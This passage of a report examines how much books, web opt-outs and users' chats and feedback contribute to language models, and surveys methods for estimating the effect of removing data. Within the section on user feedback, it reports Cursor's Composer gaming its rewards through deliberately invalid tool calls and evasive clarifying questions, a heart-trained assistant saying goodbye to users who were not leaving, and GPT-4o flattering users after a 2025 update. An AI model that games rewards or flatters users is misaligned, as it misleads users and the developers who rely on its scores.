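These gains, too, are relative to the text that the books replaced. The article doesn't give the starting scores, the size of the model, the share of data that Meta replaced or the number of runs. It's also unclear whether the gains are percentage points or percentages of the earlier score. If single-benchmark scores vary by 2 points between runs and Meta trained each version once, a gain of 5 points would be less than two standard errors. Oddly, fiction alone did better than fiction with science and technology, which may be another sign of noise.

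In the article, Nicholas Vincent argues that a model needs Tolkien's books to be sure of the answer to a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. This is probably too strong. BoolQ normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, so the books may have helped Llama read the passage better without teaching it anything about elves. Even without the passage, a model might learn the answer from the many websites that discuss Tolkien's plots. Vincent also equates a 5 percent improvement with almost 800 more correct answers, which counts all 15,942 questions in the dataset. Developers usually test on about 3,270 of them, where 5 points is around 160 answers.

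Meta argued in court that each book was worth very little as training data. According to news coverage of the case, its expert estimated that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites the expert's declaration that any one book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible" contribution to performance. It concludes that the authors' books had no determinable economic value as training data, so no market for licensing them could form.

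The two figures are consistent. If their effects added up, a hundred books that each added 0.06 percent would account for the whole 6 percent gain on BoolQ, and Meta had downloaded millions of books. The average book must therefore have had far less effect than 0.06 percent, too little for any benchmark to detect. The 0.06 percent figure reflects the limits of the test more than the value of a book, and it doesn't measure the effect of a large group of authors withholding their books together.

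Both sides had reasons to call the books valuable for one purpose and dispensable for another. Meta argued that it had to copy whole books because Llama's usefulness depended on them. The authors' lawyers argued that books were a uniquely good source of training data, but they also wanted to show that Meta could have done without piracy. In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the Kadrey plaintiffs point out that Meta had built versions of its models without Library Genesis, and they describe the benefit of the pirated works as making Meta's models "marginally better" than some competitors'. They also cite a 100-page record of Meta testing its pirated datasets almost continuously from March 2024 to February 2025. Meta probably knows much more about the value of books than the few published percentages show.

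### How the court treated the value of the books

Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that books are especially valuable for training. They are long but consistent in style and structure, which helps a model work with more text at once, and they are usually better written than web pages. He quoted a Meta employee who wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

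He also allowed that a single book might be worth too little to justify negotiating over it. But he didn't accept Meta's conclusion that no market could form, because developers would presumably still want to license many books at once. His reasoning treats the whole collection as the removed set, whereas Meta considered one book at a time.

His ruling also describes a data counterfactual that the authors could have used. He thought their best argument would have been that AI-written books will flood the market and take sales from human authors. To judge that harm, he wrote, a court should compare today's models with models trained without copyrighted books, not with a world without language models. He presumed that a model trained only on public-domain books would, other things being equal, lag significantly behind.

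The authors presented no evidence on this comparison. Meta's ablations wouldn't have been enough either, since a model's score on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of whether it can write a novel that people will buy. An ablation for this purpose would need to score the two models on the quality of the books they write, and ideally on whether readers choose those books over human-written ones. The judge wrote that any evidence a jury could have used on this point would have prevented summary judgment on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

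### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Some developers have trained language models only on public-domain and openly licensed text. In 2025, the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text, and used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 and 2 trillion tokens. The Comma models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation.

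Comma shows that a developer can build a usable model without unlicensed text. But comparing it with Llama doesn't isolate the value of that text, because the models differ in more than their data. Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, and the Comma team had two more years of published research on cleaning text and training models. If better methods raised Comma's score by 5 points and the missing text lowered it by 5, the two models would tie. An ablation would require the same team to train a second Comma in the same way on the Common Pile plus unlicensed text.

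The comparison by Fan and colleagues holds the methods fixed, but it measures the effect of respecting opt-outs, not of training only on openly licensed text. They describe the text that remains as "fully open data", which could mislead. A site that doesn't block crawlers hasn't necessarily licensed its pages, and most writing on the web is under copyright regardless of the site's robots.txt file. A developer who needed permission for every page would lose far more than 8 percent of the text.

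### How far these models are from current systems

In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The Norwegian models had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. According to a Meta strategy document quoted in Meta's court filing, an advanced model needs "tens of trillions" of high-quality tokens, which is at least a hundred times as many as Fan and colleagues used in their main experiments.

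Fan and colleagues' model trained on all sites correctly answered 28.9 percent of the questions about *New York Times* articles, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced with much stronger models, got 89.8 percent right without being shown the articles. It may have trained on the articles or on other coverage of the same events, so its score doesn't measure how much a large model's performance depends on the newspaper.

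Model size could change the results in either direction. Larger models memorise more readily, as Fan and colleagues note, and can learn a fact from fewer mentions. A large model might therefore learn an article's content from one surviving copy, which would make the original site less important. But it could also have learned rare details from the blocked sites that a small model would never have retained, in which case blocking those sites would harm it more. Whether results from small models can predict the effect of a removal on large ones is a separate research question.

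The second possibility matters most for specialised sources. Fan and colleagues say their models were too small for a reliable test of mathematics and science, which often require reasoning, so they could check only simple factual recall. But people now use language models for advanced work in these fields.

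## Chat assistants trained with and without users' conversations and votes

A company that loses its users' private chats can't recover them from copies elsewhere, as it can with newspaper articles, because nobody republishes them. But it may not need them, since developers use chats and votes mainly in post-training, where they can also use answers written by paid experts or other models. How much the users' data adds depends on which of these alternatives would replace it.

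### How a conversation becomes training data

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps of post-training. The company first trains the model to imitate good answers from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, one or more reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. User data can enter in several ways:

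- **Ratings.** A developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether users would give an answer a thumbs-up. The prediction then serves as a reward signal.
- **Complaints and edits.** When a user asks for a shorter answer, the developer can pair the original with a shorter version and train the assistant to prefer the second.
- **Accepted suggestions.** In a coding tool, the reward can come straight from the keyboard. In an open-source example, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion. Making another edit, or not pressing Tab within ten seconds, counts as rejecting it.
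- **Questions alone.** Real prompts are useful even if another model writes the answers.
- **Simulated users.** *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses real conversations to build an artificial user, then trains an assistant by having it talk to that user.

An experiment can remove one of these and keep the others, so two experiments that both train a model "without user feedback" may have removed quite different things.

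### Which assistants use consumer chats by default

OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). The setting that allows this is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts or its API (the service developers build on) unless the customer opts in.

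Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions from Claude's consumer plans if the user allows it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train the models that enforce its rules. Anthropic introduced the choice in 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* reported that people who didn't want their chats used had to opt out. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if not. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reported that training was on by default for Google's Gemini, but this is a press report, not Google's own policy.

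The companies also differ in which chats an opt-out covers. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations from training. Anthropic will also stop using chats it has already stored, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, although the data will stay in models it has already trained or started training. A simulated mass opt-out should therefore remove old and new chats for Claude, but only new ones for ChatGPT.

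### One model with none, some and much Arena data

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer gains from training on data from the site. They trained three versions of a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, drawing 0, 30 or 70 percent of the examples from the Arena. The rest came from a private collection covering instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each version trained on the same number of examples (1,300 steps of 128), so the Arena data replaced other data instead of adding to the total.

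The main test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Going from 0 to 30 percent Arena data raised the win rate by 19.2 points, and going from 30 to 70 percent raised it by only 7.2 more. With 500 questions, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain the total rise of 26 points. The 7.2-point gain is less certain because Singh and colleagues trained each version only once.

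The gain did not carry over to MMLU, where both versions with Arena data scored slightly lower. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to the Arena, but this test probably doesn't support so broad a conclusion. MMLU mostly measures knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, so better conversation was unlikely to raise the score. Open-ended questions from users of another chat service would have been a fairer test.

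Part of the benefit comes from repetition. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's prompts therefore has an advantage in the next month's ranking, even if its model is no better for people elsewhere. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has an interest in the finding because its models compete on the site. However, the researchers did not try to tune the mixture, and they consider their figures conservative.

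The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the votes. Changing the mixture changed both the questions and the answers, and no version kept the Arena's questions without its votes.

### Feedback that users give in passing

People rarely press a rating button, but they often tell an assistant that it got something wrong. Much of the public research on these remarks uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs.

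Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 search nearly 149,000 of the longer conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. About 13 percent contained some. GPT-4 then summarised what each user wanted and wrote a better answer to fit, which gave about 20,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on about as many pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4, not users, decides which answer is better. These are the win rates on ArenaHard:

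| Model | No extra training | Synthetic feedback | Users' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 15.4% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3 | 20.6% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2 | 24.9% | 27.6% | 27.9% |

The users' feedback seems to raise scores by up to 17 points compared with no extra training, but the gain over synthetic feedback is 0.3 to 1.9 points. When each model wrote its own answers instead of learning from GPT-4's, the users' feedback beat synthetic feedback by 1.4 to 6.9 points. Shi and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that the users' feedback consistently won. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of open-ended answers, Qwen 2 scored 40.6 percent with GPT-4's synthetic data and 39.4 percent with the users' data.

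Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta withheld a smaller part of the data, users' complaints about answers, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite answers that WildChat users had complained about, and trained it to prefer the rewrites. In a second version, the model wrote new answers to the same prompts without seeing the complaints. The first test below uses held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users, with OpenAI's o3 model judging which answer each user would prefer.

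| Test | Untrained | Same prompts, no complaints | With complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users' conversations | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| ArenaHard | 21.3% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |

The complaints account for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on the users' own conversations and 1.2 of the 29.9 points gained on ArenaHard. These figures give the value of only the complaints, because the middle column still relies on real users' prompts.

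Users' complaints helped much less when Jin and colleagues skipped the step that filtered out poor examples. The gain on the users' conversations fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filter relied on reward models, so those models account for some of the improvement. The researchers also found that data from 1,268 people who each contributed a little worked better than the same amount from 10 heavy users. They report that scores on reasoning tests rose too, from 26.5 to 31.8 percent, but that feedback came from simulated users.

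### The same chats with two training methods

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from a user's next message without ratings or rewritten answers. They show the model the conversation again, this time with the user's next message included, and check how likely it now finds each token of the original answer:

$$g_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

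Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y<sub>i</sub>* is a token of the answer, *y<sub><i</sub>* is the part of the answer before it, and *o* is the user's next message. *π* is the probability that the model gives the token. Training makes the token more likely if *g<sub>i</sub>* is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the model gives the extra words a lower probability when the complaint is included, and it learns to leave them out. If the next message changes the subject, *g<sub>i</sub>* stays near zero and the model learns almost nothing.

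The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. When trained instead on 14,000 conversations picked at random, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 0.6 on ArenaHard's mathematics and coding questions. Differences this small could come from variation between runs.

The results for the smaller Qwen3-4B are harder to dismiss. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 with the hindsight method. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained it to imitate the assistant's replies in the same collection, the score fell to 18.9. Older and weaker models had written many of those replies, and users had often complained about them. The same chats therefore raised the score by about 8 points or lowered it by 19, depending on the training method.

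### Coding tools that learn from their users

Coding tools get clearer signals, because a programmer either keeps a suggestion or doesn't. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. Cursor used such signals to train Tab to recognise when not to make a suggestion. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, according to Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

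Cursor now does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses, retrains the model, tests it and releases it. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, and Cursor had already trained the model in simulated coding environments. The comparison doesn't include a version that got the same amount of further training without user data.

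Composer also learned to score well without helping. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command, so the model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the rewards.

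### When user data makes an assistant worse

In the best-controlled case, the content of users' complaints made models worse at longer, harder questions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for WildChat conversations in which users were dissatisfied, either with or without being given the complaint. They then trained two older models on each set of answers, five times each. With the complaints included, Mistral 7B's score rose from 5.77 to 6.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, but fell from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users. Vicuna 7B showed the same pattern, with a smaller loss.

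The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thank a model for complying with requests it should refuse.

Meta rewarded a chat assistant for predicted user approval and tested it on live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the assistant with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to another reward, a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

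| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so the 28 percent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. They often give them at the end of a pleasant chat, and the model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The value of the hearts data is positive if the quality score counts hearts and negative if it measures helpfulness. Han and colleagues attribute part of the trade-off to a fixed training budget, since training used to increase hearts is not available for the other goals.

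OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it had already released. An update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

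OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, so this was not an ablation. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. Each had looked beneficial on its own, so the harm may have come from the combination. Nobody outside the company can tell how much flattery would have remained without the ratings.

Still, the episode shows how user data can have a negative leave-one-out value, meaning that the model would be better without it. A company that notices this can stop using the data. OpenAI didn't notice in time because it had no pre-release test for flattery, and the users in its small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that something was wrong, but the company relied on the users' ratings instead.

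### What only the providers can measure

The public experiments are a poor guide to how much worse ChatGPT or Claude would be without consumer chats. Most use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and conversations from WildChat, which were held with versions of ChatGPT that are now years old. People ask today's assistants for different things and complain about different mistakes.

Providers could compare models trained with and without their own logs, and some already compare candidate models routinely. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for its coding assistant, varying the training data and other factors, and tests them on live users. But providers publish few ablations of their logs. OpenAI says shared content makes its models more accurate and better at solving users' problems, but gives no figure. Outsiders also don't know how many people opt out, or how much of the post-training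 data comes from chats.

Even a published ablation could miss part of what users contribute. OpenAI uses ratings and usage patterns from live trials to help decide which model to release, so users would influence ChatGPT even if it never trained on their conversations. Oard raised a similar objection to Google's test.

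## Estimating the effect of removal without full retraining

Finding every contributor's leave-one-out value by retraining takes one run with all the data and one more for each contributor. Fan and colleagues needed one extra run to remove 1,158 news publishers together, but removing them one at a time would have taken 1,158 extra runs. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 512 GPUs for three days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 1,158 runs would take more than 40 million GPU-hours, with only one random seed per run.

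Testing groups takes even more compute, because there are so many possible combinations. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) divided a collection of academic papers into 128 portions. They calculated that training a separate model on each pair of portions would take 81,280 GPU-hours, and on each set of three about 5.1 million, even though the models have only 130 million parameters.

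For most removals, researchers estimate the effect instead of retraining the full model. They train smaller models, fit a regression to models trained on random subsets of the data, calculate the effect from gradients, or build the model in parts that they can remove later.

### Training a small model instead

The most direct substitute for full retraining is a proxy model. The researcher trains one small model with all the data and another without the removed set, usually on much less text than the large model would get. The difference between their scores is a guide to the effect at full size. This comparison can mislead when a large model learns something from the removed data that a small one can't, such as the details of rare diseases.

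In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. On four of the tests, the losses of the large model, which had 760 million parameters, varied across the datasets in much the same way as those of a 57-million-parameter model that took 175 times less compute to train. The match was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test factual questions, and it got worse on both as the small model's size decreased.

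Khaddaj and colleagues also found that a proxy's loss can be informative even when its accuracy is no better than guessing, which is a good reason to score proxies by loss. But six of their ten datasets were single sources such as Wikipedia. Removing one source from a large collection changes it far less than these sources differ from each other, so the effect of a removal is probably harder to predict.

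Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets that were more alike, including versions of Dolma without Reddit or without code. Their 25 collections form 300 pairs. In about 80 percent of the pairs, comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which collection would produce the better billion-parameter model. Training each small model took about 2 percent of the compute needed for a large one. The predictions were wrong for around 60 pairs, compared with the 150 expected from guessing. If the errors are mostly in pairs whose large models perform similarly, as one would expect, a collection and the same collection minus one source would be among the hardest pairs to predict.

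They also tried to extrapolate from several sizes of model, using a curve of the form

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is compute, and *A*, *α* and *E* are numbers fitted separately for each dataset. Another curve converts loss into accuracy. For the same compute, none of the eight versions of this method picked the better dataset more reliably than comparing models trained at a single small size. This is disappointing for anyone valuing data, because a reliable curve would also have given the size of the loss at full scale.

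How well a proxy works depends on the test. Tiny models were enough to predict which datasets would do well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions on which Meta's pirated books appeared to help, the only proxies that did much better than chance were partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models. Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to correct answers helped a great deal on some other tests. On five benchmarks, including two programming benchmarks, this method predicted more than 80 percent of the winners with 0.01 percent of the compute.

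Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset, whereas a developer would tune them to the data. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In one of their experiments, training on a dataset called DCLM gave better results than training on a version with more repeated text removed, but slightly raising the learning rate reversed the ranking.

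Their explanation starts from what one training step does to the test loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{train}}$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, and the gradients *g*<sub>test</sub> and *g*<sub>train</sub> describe how the loss on the test data and on the training data would change if each parameter were slightly larger. *H* describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term is large when the training data moves the model in a direction that also lowers the test loss. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can reverse the ranking of two datasets. At very low rates, the first term determines their ranking.

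Wang and colleagues therefore trained proxies at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual learning rate. They used 23 datasets, six of which were the Pile, a public text collection, with one source left out. To check the proxies, they trained larger models and tuned the settings separately for each dataset. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was below 0.75 for proxies trained at the usual rates and above 0.92 for those trained at low rates. (Getting 80 percent of pairs right normally corresponds to a rank correlation of around 0.8, so the two studies roughly agree about ordinary proxies.)

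A proxy trained this way can rank removals by their effect but is unreliable for estimating how large each effect is, because a model trained at a very low learning rate has learned little, and the gap between two such models isn't the gap that users would notice. Wang and colleagues also tested only models of up to a billion parameters and a single pass over the data. The size of the loss from a removal can be estimated better by training proxies of several sizes and checking whether the loss grows or shrinks, although the fitted curves' failure suggests caution about extending the trend very far.

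### Training on random subsets

Proxies reduce the compute each run needs, but the number of runs still grows with the number of removals. With regression, each run can help estimate the value of every source at once. The researcher trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data and records its score. A linear regression then predicts the score from the sources included in each subset, and the coefficient for a source estimates how much it adds to the score.

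With three sources, there are only eight possible subsets. These scores are invented:

| News | Forum posts | Textbooks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20 |
| Yes | No | No | 40 |
| No | Yes | No | 38 |
| No | No | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 44 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 48 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 54 |

The regression writes 1 for each source that a subset includes and 0 for each source it leaves out. The best fit to the eight scores is

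$$\text{score} \approx 23.5 + 13 \times \text{news} + 11 \times \text{forum} + 10 \times \text{textbooks}$$

Textbooks add 10 points whatever other sources are included, so their coefficient equals their leave-one-out value. News and forum posts overlap. News adds 20 points without the forum posts and 6 with them, and its coefficient is the average, 13. That coefficient overstates the loss from removing only news from the full training data, which is 6 points. But the coefficients predict the effect of removing both sources better than the leave-one-out values do. Removing both lowers the score by 24 points, from 54 to 30. The coefficients of 13 and 11 also add up to 24, while the leave-one-out values add up to only 10. With more than two overlapping sources, the sum of the coefficients usually wouldn't match the loss exactly.

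The sampling method therefore changes what the coefficients measure. If each source has a 90 percent chance of inclusion instead of 50 percent, most subsets include forum posts, and the expected coefficient for news falls to 7.4, close to its leave-one-out value. Researchers should draw large subsets to predict the effect of small removals from the full data, and some small subsets as well to predict the effect of a mass withdrawal.

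*Datamodels* (2022) introduced this kind of regression for trained models and tested it on small images. It reports that a linear formula almost perfectly predicted the outputs of models trained on new subsets of the data, when those outputs were averaged over 100 models per subset to remove most of the random variation between runs. The method was practical only because the networks were small and quick to train.

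Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, defined a similar quantity, the average marginal effect:

$$\text{AME}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(R \cup \{s\}) - U(R)\,\right]$$

*R* is a random subset of the data without source *s*, *U* is the quality score, and 𝔼 means the average over many such subsets. In most of their experiments, Lin and colleagues first picked an inclusion probability of 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent at random, then used it to draw the subset. They wanted small subsets because, in one of their tests, removing a random half of the training pictures made no difference to the prediction they were studying. The leave-one-out value of each picture was therefore close to zero, although the pictures together clearly mattered. (If every inclusion probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the average marginal effect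 is the Shapley value.)

To reduce the number of models they had to train, Lin and colleagues assumed that only a few data sources matter. They used LASSO, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. The number of models it needs grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. This works well for finding a few poisoned pictures among thousands. It works badly for a service where millions of people each contribute a little, because the regression may give all of them a value of zero. Grouping users by language or subject first would make the assumption more reasonable. Lin and colleagues also describe a version for nested groups, such as users and the individual items each one supplied.

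### Calculating the effect from gradients

Influence functions need only one trained model. At the end of training, each example still pulls the parameters in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and all the pulls balance. Removing some examples upsets the balance, and the formula estimates where the parameters would settle:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

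- *θ̂* is the list of the trained model's parameters.
- *S* is the removed set, and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on training example *i*.
- ∇*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of that loss. Added up over *S*, the gradients give the pull that disappears.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*<sup>−1</sup>, converts the missing pull into a movement of the parameters.
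- *f* is the number of interest, such as the loss on a test question, and ∇*f* converts the movement into a change in that number. The symbol ⊤ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

If *f* is a loss, a positive Δ*f* means that the removed data was helping.

The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change. To see the error for larger changes, suppose a model with a single parameter predicts the same rating for every film. It is trained on 100 ratings that average 4 stars, and the removed ratings average 5 stars.

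| Ratings removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.0101 |
| 25 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The estimate is too small because *H* includes the curvature from all 100 ratings, but only 75 or 50 still constrain the prediction after the removal. Redundancy causes a similar error because the formula adds up the effects of removing single examples. If a hundred examples repeat the same fact and removing any one changes nothing, the formula predicts that removing all of them will change nothing.

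Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing groups of training examples. For each of five datasets, they trained a simple classifier, then removed 1,700 different groups containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the examples. They chose groups of similar examples to make the formula fail. It usually underestimated the effects, sometimes badly, but it put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. They also constructed cases in which the order was wrong, so these results are not guaranteed to hold for other datasets.

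A further experiment estimated the influence of each crowdworker who had written sentences for a language task. A worker's influence was unrelated to how many examples the worker had supplied, so counting contributions would have been a poor way to find the most valuable workers.

These classifiers satisfied the formula's main assumptions, that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. A neural network's loss has many low points, training usually stops before reaching one, and the order of the data affects which one it approaches. The Hessian is also far too big to use directly, since for a model with 7 billion parameters it would be a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns.

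TRAK, a method from 2023, uses approximations to avoid the large table. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it treats the trained model as linear near its final parameters, uses random projections to shorten each example's gradient to a manageable list of numbers, and averages the estimates over a few trained models. The survey describes the results as comparable to those of datamodels, with much less computation.

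Researchers test such estimates by retraining on random subsets of the data and measuring the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, called the linear datamodeling score. Khaddaj and colleagues got a score of about 0.21 with TRAK on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Using gradients from models a thousand times smaller lowered the score only to 0.19, so small proxy models can supply the gradients with little loss of accuracy. Both scores show weak agreement, partly because the losses also depend on randomness in training, which no estimate based on the data can predict.

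*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the randomness in training by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that it can estimate how one particular model would have turned out with different data. It works backward through the saved steps of training to calculate exactly how a slight change in each example's weight would have altered the result, rather than approximating the effect from the finished model. It then extrapolates from a slight change to full removal.

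After removing a random 1 percent of the data, they got these scores:

| Model and data | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on pictures | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

For small removals, MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, which earlier methods got wrong by orders of magnitude. Its scores were lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20 percent of the data, because the method still extrapolates in a straight line. They removed examples at random rather than all the work of one group. They also held the seed fixed, so their scores don't measure how well MAGIC predicts a training run with a new seed, which would also vary by chance.

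The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be repeated for every test question examined separately. The method works for any single number measured on the model, so researchers valuing data could use the average loss over a whole benchmark, which should need only one calculation. A more serious restriction is that training has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard training procedures don't. One workaround is to start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but it then misses the effect of the data used before that point.

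Other recent work tries to make the older approach practical for large models. Even after compressing the gradients, the curvature table for one layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, can take more than 80 gigabytes. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) store a much simpler approximation of each gradient and keep only the most important directions of curvature. In one test, comparing 1,000 queries with 233,000 training examples took 7 seconds instead of 211. They applied the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, using up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method and getting results of similar or better quality.

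Their experiments show that a developer can now run these calculations on a large model, but not that the estimates would match the results of retraining it. Li and colleagues compared their estimates with retrained models at the scale of GPT-2 small. GPT-2 is a common choice, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also uses it, with 100 models that each trained on half of the text. Predicting the effect of removing half the data is very different from predicting the effect of removing 1 percent, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the removals were similar.

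Duplicated text is a particular problem for these methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested them on collections that differed in one property at a time and found that redundancy made attribution worse. The web contains a lot of redundant text, as Fan and colleagues found with copies of *New York Times* articles. A gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing a newspaper is therefore least reliable when copies of its articles have the most influence on that effect.

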